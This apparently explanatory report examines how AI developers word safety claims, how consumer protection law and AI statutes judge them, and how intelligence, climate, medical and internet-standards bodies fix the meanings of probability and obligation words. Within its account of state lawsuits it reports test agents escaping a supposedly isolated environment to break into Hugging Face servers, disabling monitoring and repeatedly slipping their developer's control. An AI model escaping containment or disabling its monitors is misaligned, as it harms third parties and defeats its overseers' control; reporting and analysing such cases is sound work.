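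If the reports were right, "Grok no longer edits such images" would have been false. But X's statement could still be true, because "measures to prevent" describes a purpose, much like "designed to prevent". The statement also covered only the editing of existing images by the Grok account on X. Bloomberg's headline, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), replaced the purpose with a result, "editing" with "making", and the Grok account with Grok as a whole.

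X announced a separate limit that would block users from creating images of people in bikinis or underwear, but only in places where doing so is illegal (Channels TV, 2026). The claim is limited to a named condition, but that condition depends on the location of the user, not of the person in the image. A user in a country that allows such images could still create one of a woman in a country that bans them.

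xAI could have supported a stronger claim by switching off the editing of photos of people altogether, on every version of Grok. Outsiders could then have checked whether the feature was gone. If it wanted to keep the feature for harmless edits, it could have published how many of a set of test requests succeeded before and after the change, with separate figures for the X account, the app and the website.

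## How consumer protection law and AI statutes read safety claims

A company that overstates a safeguard can break the law even if every sentence it publishes is literally true. In the United States, consumer protection law covers claims about AI in the same way as claims about other products. California and the European Union have added rules for developers of the most capable models.

### The test for deception

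The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The company need not have intended to mislead anyone. The FTC presumes that health and safety claims are material.

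The FTC judges a claim by the overall impression it leaves, so a company is responsible for what it implies as well as what it says. If reasonable customers take "We addressed harmful answers" to mean the company fixed the problem, it has in effect made that claim too. A correct caveat further down the page may not help, because the FTC accepts that a reasonable person may read only the headline.

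An advertisement can be deceptive even if it misleads only a minority of readers. In the early 1970s the FTC objected to advertisements for "The Safe Tire", which some people took to mean that every Firestone tyre was free of defects. A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's order in 1973 and said it would be hard to overturn a finding of deception if an advertisement misled 15%, or even 10%, of buyers. If courts treated AI safety claims the same way, a developer's use of "mitigated" could be found deceptive even when only one reader in seven took it to mean "eliminated".

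When a company aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. A safety researcher who reads "prevents" in a system card will allow for failures, but a parent who reads it in an advertisement may not.

A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, which lawyers call substantiation. If an advertisement mentions tests, the company must have run them. Otherwise, the amount of evidence it needs depends partly on the harm a false claim could do, the cost of getting better evidence, and what experts in the field would expect. A developer that advertises a filter in May and first tests it in June has broken this rule even if the filter works.

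Firestone broke this rule with another slogan, that one of its tyres "stops 25% quicker". The company had run its tests on wet, smooth concrete, but the slogan didn't mention this. A developer makes the same mistake if it tests a filter only in English and then advertises the success rate without saying so.

### Puffery and the safety verbs

Puffery is praise so vague or exaggerated that ordinary buyers don't rely on it, and the FTC generally doesn't pursue it. The usual test is whether anyone could prove the claim false. "The best coffee in town" is puffery, while "half the caffeine" is a factual claim.

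Context can turn puffery into a factual claim. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery by itself, but became a factual claim when the company ran it alongside advertisements comparing its sauce and dough with Pizza Hut's. Pizza Hut still lost its lawsuit because it hadn't shown that the claim affected what people bought.

No court appears to have ruled on the five safety verbs in a case about AI. The table applies the general test to them.

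| Claim | Puffery or fact? | What the company should hold beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety is core to our mission" | Puffery, if it stands alone | Nothing, unless the context adds a factual claim |
| "We address harmful answers" | A fact about effort | A working safeguard, because many readers will infer one |
| "The filter is designed to prevent harmful answers" | A fact about purpose | Evidence that it works, for the same reason |
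| "The filter mitigates (or reduces) harmful answers" | A fact about results | A comparison with a baseline, showing an effect about as large as readers will expect |
| "The filter prevents harmful answers" | A fact about results | Evidence that failures are at least very rare |
| "The filter eliminates harmful answers" | A fact about results | A reason to believe that there are no failures |

All five verbs count as factual claims, though "address" is a borderline case. A company could defend "address" by naming the work it has done. It would struggle to argue that nobody relies on the word, since people read about a safeguard to find out whether a product is safe enough to use.

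Weak wording gives less legal protection than its writers may expect. The FTC's 2022 guidance on health products warns that vague qualifiers such as "may" and "helps" are unlikely to be adequate when the evidence is limited. In a pomegranate juice case, the commission also gave little weight to adjectives such as "promising" and "encouraging", which made the studies sound better instead of limiting the claim. A federal appeals court largely upheld that decision in 2015. The fish oil experiment described earlier supports the FTC's caution, because "supports heart health" persuaded as many people as a claim that named the disease.

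In 2024, the FTC acted against IntelliVision, which had advertised its facial recognition software as free of gender and racial bias. The FTC alleged that the company lacked evidence for the claim. "Free of bias", like "eliminated", is an absolute claim, so a company that makes it has to rule out every exception.

Comparisons are harder to classify. Altman called Astra OpenAI's "most aligned model ever", and "aligned" has no agreed measure, which suggests puffery. But OpenAI published test scores for Astra and its predecessors on the same day, and a customer who had seen them could reasonably take his remark as a summary of the results.

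### Pieces Technologies and its error rate

Numerical claims generally don't count as puffery. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals an AI product that summarised patients' conditions for doctors and nurses. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. The Texas attorney general investigated under the state's deceptive trade practices law, alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals, and announced a settlement in September 2024.

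Pieces paid no fine and denied wrongdoing, saying it had represented its error rate accurately. It agreed that if it advertised such a figure again, it would either explain what the figure meant and how it had calculated it, or have an independent auditor check it. It also agreed to tell customers about harmful uses of its products.

By the rule of three, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 independent summaries without a severe hallucination to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000, as it originally claimed. A clinician checking one summary a minute would need 5,000 hours. A single severe hallucination would raise the requirement to about 474,000 summaries. The claimed rate also depended on how Pieces distinguished severe hallucinations from ordinary ones, which a hospital couldn't learn from the rate itself.

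The settlement doesn't establish the true error rate, since no court examined the evidence. It does show that the regulator thought the claim lacked a definition and a method more than a better number. A similar problem arose in 2025, when the FTC alleged that Workado had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate although it was only 53% accurate on general writing. The model had been built mainly for academic text.

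### Florida's complaint

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also named Altman as a defendant. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) applies a test much like the FTC's: whether a claim or omission is "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances".

One of the statements it quotes contains a safety verb, "mitigating". OpenAI's website describes safety as "the practice of enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones" and calls it "core to our mission". The statement defines a goal without mentioning ChatGPT, a particular harm or any amount of mitigation, so OpenAI would have a good argument that it is puffery.

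Florida cites that statement alongside advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm, social media posts that promote it for managing healthcare, and a LinkedIn post whose web address includes the words "chatgpt-helps-keep-teens-safe-by-default". As with the pizza slogan, a court could decide that this context turns a general commitment to safety into a claim about the product. "Helps keep teens safe by default" is the more promising target for the state because it names a group of users and a result.

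Florida states its central accusations in its own words rather than quoting OpenAI. It alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that ChatGPT is safe to use and falsely represented that it goes through adequate safety testing. To support the second allegation, the state says OpenAI cut months of testing for GPT-4o to one week in 2024 to launch before Google. "Adequate", like "sufficient", depends on a threshold. If OpenAI never used the word, Florida will have to show that reasonable consumers inferred it from what the company did publish.

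Florida also alleges deception by omission, because the advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. OpenAI could reply that ChatGPT itself displays a disclaimer that it can make mistakes. A court would then have to decide whether people who had seen the advertisements would notice the disclaimer and understand how serious the mistakes could be.

In its complaint, Florida treats one of OpenAI's hedges as an admission. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 warned that the model "may generate undesirable content", including advice on how to commit crimes, if a user's input is unsafe. Florida argues that the company has therefore known for years that its product is "actually advising users" on dangerous acts. Florida omits both the "may" and the condition about unsafe input. The warning shows that OpenAI knew of the risk, but it doesn't show how often the model gave such advice.

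### The October lawsuits and the FTC's demands

Eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to the Associated Press's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they too accuse the company of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing.

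States suing OpenAI focus on the word "safe" in their public statements. Arkansas Attorney General Tim Griffin alleged that OpenAI "represented to Arkansans that ChatGPT was safe" while knowing of significant risks (Stan, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*, 2026). Nebraska alleges that OpenAI led the public to believe ChatGPT is a safe tool (KVSH, *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT*, 2026). Neither passage quotes OpenAI calling ChatGPT safe without qualification. The states may not need such a statement, because a reasonable consumer can get that impression from many smaller claims.

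OpenAI hedged its reply. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes the company as describing its protections for young people as "industry-leading" and adding that "no system can be perfect". The company also called for industry-wide policies. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, paraphrases OpenAI as saying that the version for teenagers has safeguards "designed to reduce" exposure to self-harm, violence and other content.

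That last phrase commits the company only to aiming for a reduction. Yet a parent could easily take it to mean that the safeguards work well. According to Associated Press, the campaign group Common Sense Media had reported the week before that some of them did not work as intended. That report would not disprove "designed to reduce", but it would be relevant to a court assessing the overall impression the claim gives.

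Texas followed with its own lawsuit on 23 October. Smalley (2026) reported in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* that the state alleges OpenAI markets ChatGPT as safe while its safeguards are failing, and that it wants Altman held personally liable. Texas is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, the same maximum that Florida cites. Because a state can have millions of users, the total would depend heavily on whether a court counted violations by advertisement, viewer or customer.

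Several states are seeking changes to OpenAI's conduct as well as money. Arkansas has asked the court to stop the company from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work. If the court agreed, OpenAI would have to supply evidence for the safeguards however it worded its claims about them.

In October 2026 the FTC also issued demands for documents, including marketing materials. Such a demand is not an accusation. To apply the deception test, the FTC's staff need both marketing materials, to establish what impression customers received, and internal test results, to establish what evidence the company had at the time.

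### California and the test environment

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI, objecting that the company had failed to confirm that its "secure and isolated" environment was secure or isolated.

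Their letter quotes OpenAI's disclosure that the agents ran "without production classifiers used to prevent models from pursuing high-risk cyber activity". Here "used to prevent" describes the classifiers' purpose, and OpenAI was reporting that it had left them off.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. The state alleges in the introduction to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it robustly monitored its models and tested them in secure sandboxes. It calls these assurances misleading because, it says, OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that the safeguards were too weak.

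The table separates what OpenAI wrote from how the states describe it.

| Source | OpenAI's own words | The states' account |
|---|---|---|
| Florida's complaint | Safety means "mitigating" AI's negative impacts | OpenAI assured the public that ChatGPT is safe to use |
| Florida's complaint | GPT-4 "may generate undesirable content" when given unsafe input | OpenAI knew that ChatGPT was advising people on dangerous acts |
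| The August letter | The agents ran without classifiers "used to prevent" risky cyber activity | The environment was only "purportedly isolated" |
| Introduction to California's complaint | No assurance quoted directly | OpenAI described sandboxes "sufficiently fortified to prevent the models from breaking out" |

California's paraphrase uses the words "robust", "sufficiently" and "prevent", which together make a strong claim. OpenAI's exact wording will matter in court. If it had written that its sandboxes were "designed to" contain models, the state's paraphrase would have made the claim stronger.

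The state may also have to show that the assurances were of a kind that mattered to the public. OpenAI could argue that nobody chooses a chatbot because of how its maker isolates experiments. California could answer that businesses give OpenAI's agents access to their own systems and would want to know whether the company can control them.

*Kasky v. Nike* (2002) is a precedent for applying the law to claims about a company's conduct as well as its products. California's supreme court held that Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech because they were meant to influence customers. Commercial speech has less constitutional protection. The case settled before trial, so no court decided whether the statements were false. OpenAI might still argue that a technical report is part of scientific debate, not commerce.

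OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri describing "an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address misaligned model activity". He said the steps included publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening safeguards. Because "address" describes an effort here, Pusateri did not say in this statement how much the problem has shrunk.

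The allegations in all these lawsuits are untested. The states still have to prove that OpenAI made the claims described in their complaints, that those claims would mislead reasonable people, and that they mattered to consumers.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, prohibits a "frontier developer" from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models" or about "its management of catastrophic risk". Frontier developers are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, also must not mislead people about "its implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework".

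An exception covers a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must hold. An engineer who believes that a filter works without having tested it may be acting in good faith but not reasonably.

The exception makes SB 53 less strict than ordinary consumer law, under which a sincere but mistaken claim can still be deceptive. A developer that wrote "we have reduced this risk to a low level" after careful tests, and later learned that the model had recognised them as tests, would have a good defence under SB 53. It could still lose a consumer protection case if the sentence misled customers.

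The Act limits catastrophic risk to incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must result from a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. A claim that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers would normally fall outside this definition. An assurance about sandboxes might count as a statement about how the developer manages catastrophic risk, even if the model escape that exposed the problem did far less damage than the threshold.

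The Act requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they apply "mitigations to address the potential for catastrophic risks", but it doesn't define "mitigate" or "address". A developer can meet this duty by describing its process, without stating how much risk it will accept. If it then departs from that description, only the attorney general can seek a fine.

The title page of California's November complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The unfair competition law also covers practices that other statutes make unlawful, so it can overlap with SB 53.

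### What "acceptable" means in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Developers that sign the safety chapter promise to go ahead with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are "acceptable".

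The Code doesn't attach a number to "acceptable". Each developer must define and justify its own criteria. For the main risks, the developer must divide models into measurable tiers based mostly on their capabilities, with at least one tier that the current model hasn't reached. It must then explain how it uses the tiers to decide what is acceptable.

The developer must also leave a safety margin to allow for tests that underestimate a model, improvements after testing, and safeguards that attackers get around. An estimate just under the developer's limit would therefore not be enough.

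So "acceptable" means that the model has met standards its developer set and defended, with some room for error. Two developers could use the word for quite different levels of risk. But the Code also requires the developer to justify its conclusion in detail in a report to the EU's AI Office, and to describe the conditions under which the justification would stop holding. For a model that is safe mainly because of its limited abilities, one of those conditions, which a bare rating of "low" leaves out, would be a more capable successor.

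The public may see only a summary of this report. Under the AI Act, developers separately face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if they give EU regulators incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request.

### Precision, vaguer hedges or silence

These laws give a developer some reason to describe its filter precisely, some reason to describe it vaguely and some reason not to mention it.

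Precise safety claims are easier to substantiate. A company can easily defend "In our English-language test, the filter cut harmful answers from 200 to 20 per 1,000 requests" because it has the records and claims nothing beyond them. "Our filter prevents harmful answers" could lead to a dispute over what readers understood. The Pieces settlement also gives companies a reason to explain their figures.

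Pieces attracted attention because it published a figure. If it had called its summaries "highly accurate", Texas would have found the claim much harder to disprove. The puffery rule protects claims that nobody can check, which are also the least useful to readers. The FTC can limit this protection by looking at the overall impression a claim gives, but proving what that impression was takes surveys and expert witnesses, whereas a recount may be enough to disprove a false figure.

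Developers have an even stronger incentive to be vague when they make promises about the future, because SB 53 lets California enforce firm commitments in their frameworks. Zhu found that framework commitments mostly weakened, which is consistent with this incentive, though competition and changing science could also explain the weakening.

States' use of OpenAI's disclosures gives companies a reason to stay silent about their models' limitations. Florida cites the GPT-4 report as proof of what OpenAI knew. According to Boone, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cites OpenAI's own reports that its agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company lawyer could conclude that limitations disclosed in a system card become evidence in a lawsuit.

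But a frank warning can also help a defendant show that it didn't mislead anyone. The states mainly object to the gap between what OpenAI knew and what it told its customers. Removing the warning from the system card would not close that gap, and investigators can obtain the internal test results anyway. Moving the warning closer to the marketing claim would be safer.

OpenAI's record on disclosing incidents is mixed so far. Stan reports that after the October lawsuits, Pusateri said the company would continue to share details of cases in which its AI had misbehaved. California alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to provide full details. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state describing the documents it received as "just a smattering of publicly available information".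 OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

Disclosure rules make it harder for developers to stay silent. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, but it lets them redact details to protect trade secrets or security and choose their own wording. The most likely result is uneven disclosure, because developers have good reason to be precise about tests they have already run, vague about future commitments, and quiet about incidents that no law requires them to report. Researchers could check this by comparing system cards from before June 2026 with later ones, but new models and new laws arrived in the same months, which would make the effect of the lawsuits hard to isolate.

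## Fixed vocabularies in climate science, intelligence, engineering and medicine

California requires large developers to describe their "mitigations" without defining the word, and the EU lets each developer define "acceptable" for itself. Other fields have tried to settle the meaning of such words in advance by publishing fixed vocabularies, lists that tie each word to a definition, a range of numbers or a level of evidence.

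### Sherman Kent and ICD 203

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board behind the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent put them at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which surprised the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent (1964) writes in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he asked the other board members the same question. Their figures ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all approved the sentence.

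Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table matching phrases to odds. They began with 11 phrases and tried to assign each a number, but the differences between neighbouring phrases were too fine for any intelligence to support. So they started again with five ranges of odds and found a phrase for each.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, now sets a longer scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). The table compares Kent's ranges with those in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) and with a scale from Britain's Defence Intelligence, reproduced in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015).

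| Phrase | Kent | US (ICD 203) | UK Defence Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 95–99% | Over 90% |
| Very likely | | 80–95% | 75–85% |
| Likely, probable | 63–87% | 55–80% | 55–70% |
| Even chance | 40–60% | 45–55% | |
| Realistic possibility | | | 25–50% |
| Unlikely, probably not | 20–40% | 20–45% | 15–20% |
| Very unlikely | | 5–20% | |
| Remote, almost certainly not | 2–12% | 1–5% | Under 10% |

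Kent wanted to reserve "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and to ban phrases like "serious possibility". Kent also worried about stacked hedges. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, then "we believe it is likely" means 56% (0.75 × 0.75), which hardly any writer intends. Kent therefore proposed counting only "likely".

The table never became compulsory. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that artificial definitions gave language a false precision. They also pointed out that many readers were poets too, and would miss the exact meaning however carefully an analyst chose the word. Kent admitted this, adding "I am not reconciled; I deplore it". No one could enforce the table either. If the general chairing the final meeting rewrote a sentence by hand, no junior official would tell him he had used the wrong word. Kent gave up on printing the table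 in every estimate, and an editor's note on a later copy of his essay records that the effort "did not prevail".

In the 1970s, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) tried percentages instead. According to Marchio (2014), in *If the Weatherman Can*, senior Pentagon officials had complained about vague language, and the DIA's leaders thought analysts should be able to give percentages as weather forecasters did. From January 1976, analysts added a percentage to their judgements and a letter from A to C for their confidence in the sources. The DIA then surveyed 750 readers. Only 128 replied, but most of them liked the percentages, and few cared for the letters. The agency kept the percentages, dropped the letters and arranged courses in probability for its staff.

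The practice faded within a few years. Marchio found no definitive explanation, but considers the departure of the officials who had pushed for it one of the most important reasons. Some analysts also feared that a percentage made a hunch look like a measurement. Their concern was reasonable, because the agency did not consistently track how often its judgements came true, so nobody could tell whether events rated at 70% happened about 70% of the time.

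Congress took up the problem after the agencies wrongly reported that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. A 2004 law required reviewers to check whether intelligence reports expressed uncertainty properly, and in 2015 ODNI added the ranges in the table to ICD 203. The directive's rules are much firmer than anything Kent achieved. Analysts must use the listed phrases or one set of synonyms, and anyone who mixes the two sets must tell readers that the terms mean the same thing. Agencies must train their analysts in the standards every year and review their reports, and ODNI also runs reviews. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the reviews work because, as van Gelder (2019) notes in *The ODNI Rating Scale*, the document describing how reviewers grade a report doesn't appear to be public.

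ICD 203 has had less success with a second set of words, "high", "moderate" and "low" confidence, which analysts can use to state how solid the basis for a judgement is. Researchers at the National Intelligence University (2024) wrote in 2019 that the 2007 version of the directive required confidence levels but didn't define them. Agencies agreed on the three labels but used different criteria for them, and "moderate" seems to have become the default. Sentences that combined confidence with likelihood confused senior readers, so since 2015 analysts have had to put the two in separate sentences.

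Separating likelihood from confidence did not end the confusion, because the two ideas overlap. The researchers give the example "Sylvania almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow. We have low confidence in this judgment". Each sentence follows the rules, but together they make no sense, because an analyst with poor evidence should not be almost certain.

Even professionals don't always interpret probability phrases as their own organisation defines them. Ho and colleagues compared 27 British intelligence analysts' interpretations of the phrases with the official British and American scales. On average, 56% of the interpretations fell within the British ranges and 53% within the American ones, though for most phrases the analysts were closer to the American scale than to their own. On a scale that the researchers built from the answers of 34 Canadian analysts, the figure was 79%. These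 groups are small, and an interpretation can easily fall outside a range as narrow as 15–20% for "unlikely". Britain has since adopted a different scale.

### The climate panel's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate research for the world's governments. Its reports use one set of words for probability and another for confidence. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out seven likelihood terms, from "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%) to "virtually certain" (99–100%).

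The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and has no numbers. Authors first rate the evidence as "limited", "medium" or "robust", and the agreement among experts as "low", "medium" or "high". Robust evidence and high agreement justify more confidence, though authors judge the exact level themselves. They should use a likelihood term only when their confidence is high or very high. This rule avoids the Sylvania problem, since a "very likely" finding should never rest on poor evidence.

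Under the guidance, authors also have to describe the evidence behind each judgement in the chapter, so that others can trace it. They are encouraged to write down their own views before a group discussion, because groups tend to converge and become overconfident. When they know enough to give a probability range, they should preferably give the range instead of a word from the list.

The IPCC's working groups took time to use these terms consistently. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010), the physical science group mostly used likelihood terms in the previous round of reports, while the impacts group used a mix of likelihood and confidence terms.

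On the likelihood scale, "likely" covers everything from 66% to 100%, so an event with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely". This is logically sound, just as eliminating something also reduces it, but a reader who sees "likely" will probably picture something like 66–90%.

### How readers interpret the climate scale

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested the scale on 223 people from the University of Illinois community. Each participant read 13 sentences, most of them straight from an IPCC report, and used a slider to estimate the probability the report's authors had in mind.

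The researchers divided participants into four groups. One saw only the sentences. Another could click to open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. The other two saw a range of numbers beside each phrase, either the official range or a narrower one within it. This table merges the four groups into two, according to whether the sentences included numbers.

| Phrase | Official range | Median estimate without numbers | Median estimate with numbers |
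|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers, the typical reader saw no difference between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A quarter of participants put "very likely" below 70%. When the sentences had no numbers, 53% of estimates fell outside the official ranges. Adding the numbers reduced this to 41%, even though participants could see them on the screen as they answered.

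Access to the definitions helped less. Participants also gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought a phrase allowed. For the four phrases in the table, both limits fell inside the official range 13.5% of the time in the group that could open the definitions and 6.1% in the group that couldn't.

The wording of the test sentences may explain part of the trouble with "very unlikely". The researchers rewrote some sentences to balance the test, and three of the six with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" then contained a double negative. One, for example, said that heat waves are very unlikely not to become more frequent. A reader who lost track of the negatives could have answered near 90% instead of 10%. But Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences with the same phrase, which suggests that the double negatives were not the main cause.

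*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a later study that found the same pattern across 25 samples, 17 languages and almost 11,000 responses. In every sample, people took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their average estimate for "very unlikely" was 41%, according to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). Estimates again moved closer to the official definitions when the ranges were printed in the sentences, and interpretations of the phrases became more alike across languages.

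Budescu recommends that the IPCC always print a numerical range beside each probability phrase, and that it change the ranges to match what people already think the words mean. Ho and colleagues tested the second recommendation. Among readers who had the official definitions, only 27% of British estimates and 25% of Australian estimates fell inside the official ranges. When the researchers replaced those ranges with ones based on American readers' answers, the shares rose to between 40% and 50%.

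But redrawing the ranges can make a term less precise. In one of the new scales, "very likely" starts at 75% instead of 90%. More readers would understand the term correctly because authors would be claiming less when they used it, but a scientist with strong evidence could no longer use it to distinguish 95% from 80%. Ho and colleagues would let authors recover that precision by printing a narrower range when they have one, such as "very likely (90–95%)".

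The IPCC has not adopted the proposal. When Verma, Howgego and Padma (2014) asked IPCC authors about the research, one thought the panel should consider it carefully. Another, N. H. Ravindranath, said the methods were unlikely to change because policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and raised no serious objection. The lack of objections is weak evidence that they understood, because people who misread "very unlikely" as 33% don't know they have misread it. The IPCC kept the same basic scale for its next round of reports, completed in 2023.

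Even readers who know what probability a term stands for can be misled by its wording. Juanchich (2020), in *Negations in uncertainty lexicon*, points out that the IPCC's terms for anything below 66% contain a negative, such as "unlikely", which draws attention to the event not happening. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, compared such terms with positive ones such as "a small probability" in eight experiments with 4,150 people. Participants thought there was less scientific consensus behind an outcome when the description was negative. Juanchich says in the University of Essex's *Public trust in science undermined by IPCC risk language* (2025) that communities can't safely ignore a 20% chance of extreme sea-level rise, but "unlikely" makes it sound as if they could.

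Kent had noticed the same thing in 1964. In a footnote to his essay, he warned that an analyst who calls an important event "improbable" when it has a 30% chance will probably sound more dismissive than intended.

### "Common" and "rare" side effects

European drug regulators use five words for how often a medicine causes a side effect:

| Word | Share of patients affected |
|---|---|
| Very common | 10% or more |
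| Common | 1% to 10% |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to 1% |
| Rare | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| Very rare | Under 0.01% |

These definitions make sense to people who compare medicines for a living, since a side effect that occurs in one patient in 20 comes up constantly in a busy clinic. To a patient, "common" sounds like something that happens to a large share of people. Ho and colleagues note that research has found the definitions don't match how people understand the words.

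In 2004, Knapp, Raynor and Berry measured the gap among 120 people taking statins, which lower cholesterol. They told each person about one side effect, either constipation ("common") or pancreatitis ("rare"), using either the word or a percentage. People given the word put the chance of constipation at 34% on average, while those given a percentage put it at 8%. For pancreatitis, the averages were 18% and 2%. The 18% is at least 180 times the frequency that "rare" officially means.

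Readers of these leaflets, like readers who see "very unlikely" in a climate report, think the event is more probable than the writer meant. The consequences may differ, since a patient who expects a one-in-five chance of pancreatitis could stop taking a drug that protects them from a heart attack.

European leaflets now usually print a number beside the word, as in "Common (may affect up to 1 in 10 people)". Judging by the climate experiments, this should work better than the word alone. But Knapp, Gardner and Woolf later found that people who saw both thought side effects were more likely than people who saw only the number did, so the word still misleads readers when a number is beside it.

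The medical terms also show how little definitions carry over between fields. A 7% chance is "very unlikely" in both US intelligence and IPCC reports, but "common" on a European medicine leaflet.

### "Must", "should" and "may" in internet standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes technical standards that let computers from different makers communicate. A programmer has to know which instructions are compulsory, so in 1997 Scott Bradner wrote RFC 2119, a short document that fixes the meaning of a few words:

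| Word | Meaning |
|---|---|
| MUST | An absolute requirement |
| SHOULD | Do this unless there is a valid reason not to, and understand the consequences of not doing it |
| MAY | Optional |

The keywords in RFC 2119 indicate how binding an instruction is, not how probable an event is. "May" gives permission there, whereas in "the filter may fail" it expresses uncertainty. Under RFC 2119, authors should use the keywords sparingly, only for what systems need in order to work together or to prevent behaviour that could cause harm, and not to impose a method they prefer.

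Authors who use the vocabulary include a standard sentence near the start of the document that points readers to the definitions. For 20 years it was unclear whether a lowercase "must" had the defined meaning. The IETF settled this in 2017 with RFC 8174, which applies the definitions only to words in capitals. Readers can now tell from the capitals whether a word is a technical term, which they can't do with "likely" in plain type.

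The vocabulary also makes changes easy to see. In 2015 the IETF told software makers that they SHOULD NOT use TLS 1.0, an old method of encrypting web traffic, and in 2021 it changed this to MUST NOT. Programmers could tell that the rule had become stricter and by how much. Zhu could not say the same of many changes to AI safety frameworks.

RFC 2119 suits its readers unusually well because most are engineers who read closely in order to build something from the text. If two programs implement a MUST differently, they may fail to connect. Other violations can go unnoticed, since a server that still accepts outdated encryption will run normally until someone attacks it. The IETF doesn't punish anyone for ignoring a standard, either. Three engineers proposed "MUST (BUT WE KNOW YOU WON'T)", among other terms, in an April Fools' Day document in 2013.

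### "Safe" in product standards

Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, advise the committees that write product standards to be sparing with the word "safe". Their Guide 51, last revised in 2014, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", so a product can be safe and still have some risk. The guide warns that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, and that people are likely to read the word as an assurance of no risk.

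The guide recommends avoiding "safe" and "safety" as descriptions when they add no useful information, and naming what the product does instead. A "safety helmet" becomes a "protective helmet", and "safety floor covering" becomes "slip-resistant floor covering". The second replacement is better because "slip-resistant" shows a buyer which danger the floor guards against and suggests a test, while "protective" is hardly more specific than "safety".

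ISO still has a standard for "safety footwear", revised in 2021, and a separate one for "protective footwear". The toecap of safety footwear has to withstand an impact of 200 joules, compared with 100 for protective footwear. This arguably complies with the guide, because "safety" now adds information. But a shopper who hasn't read the standards can't tell from the names that safety footwear has to withstand twice the impact.

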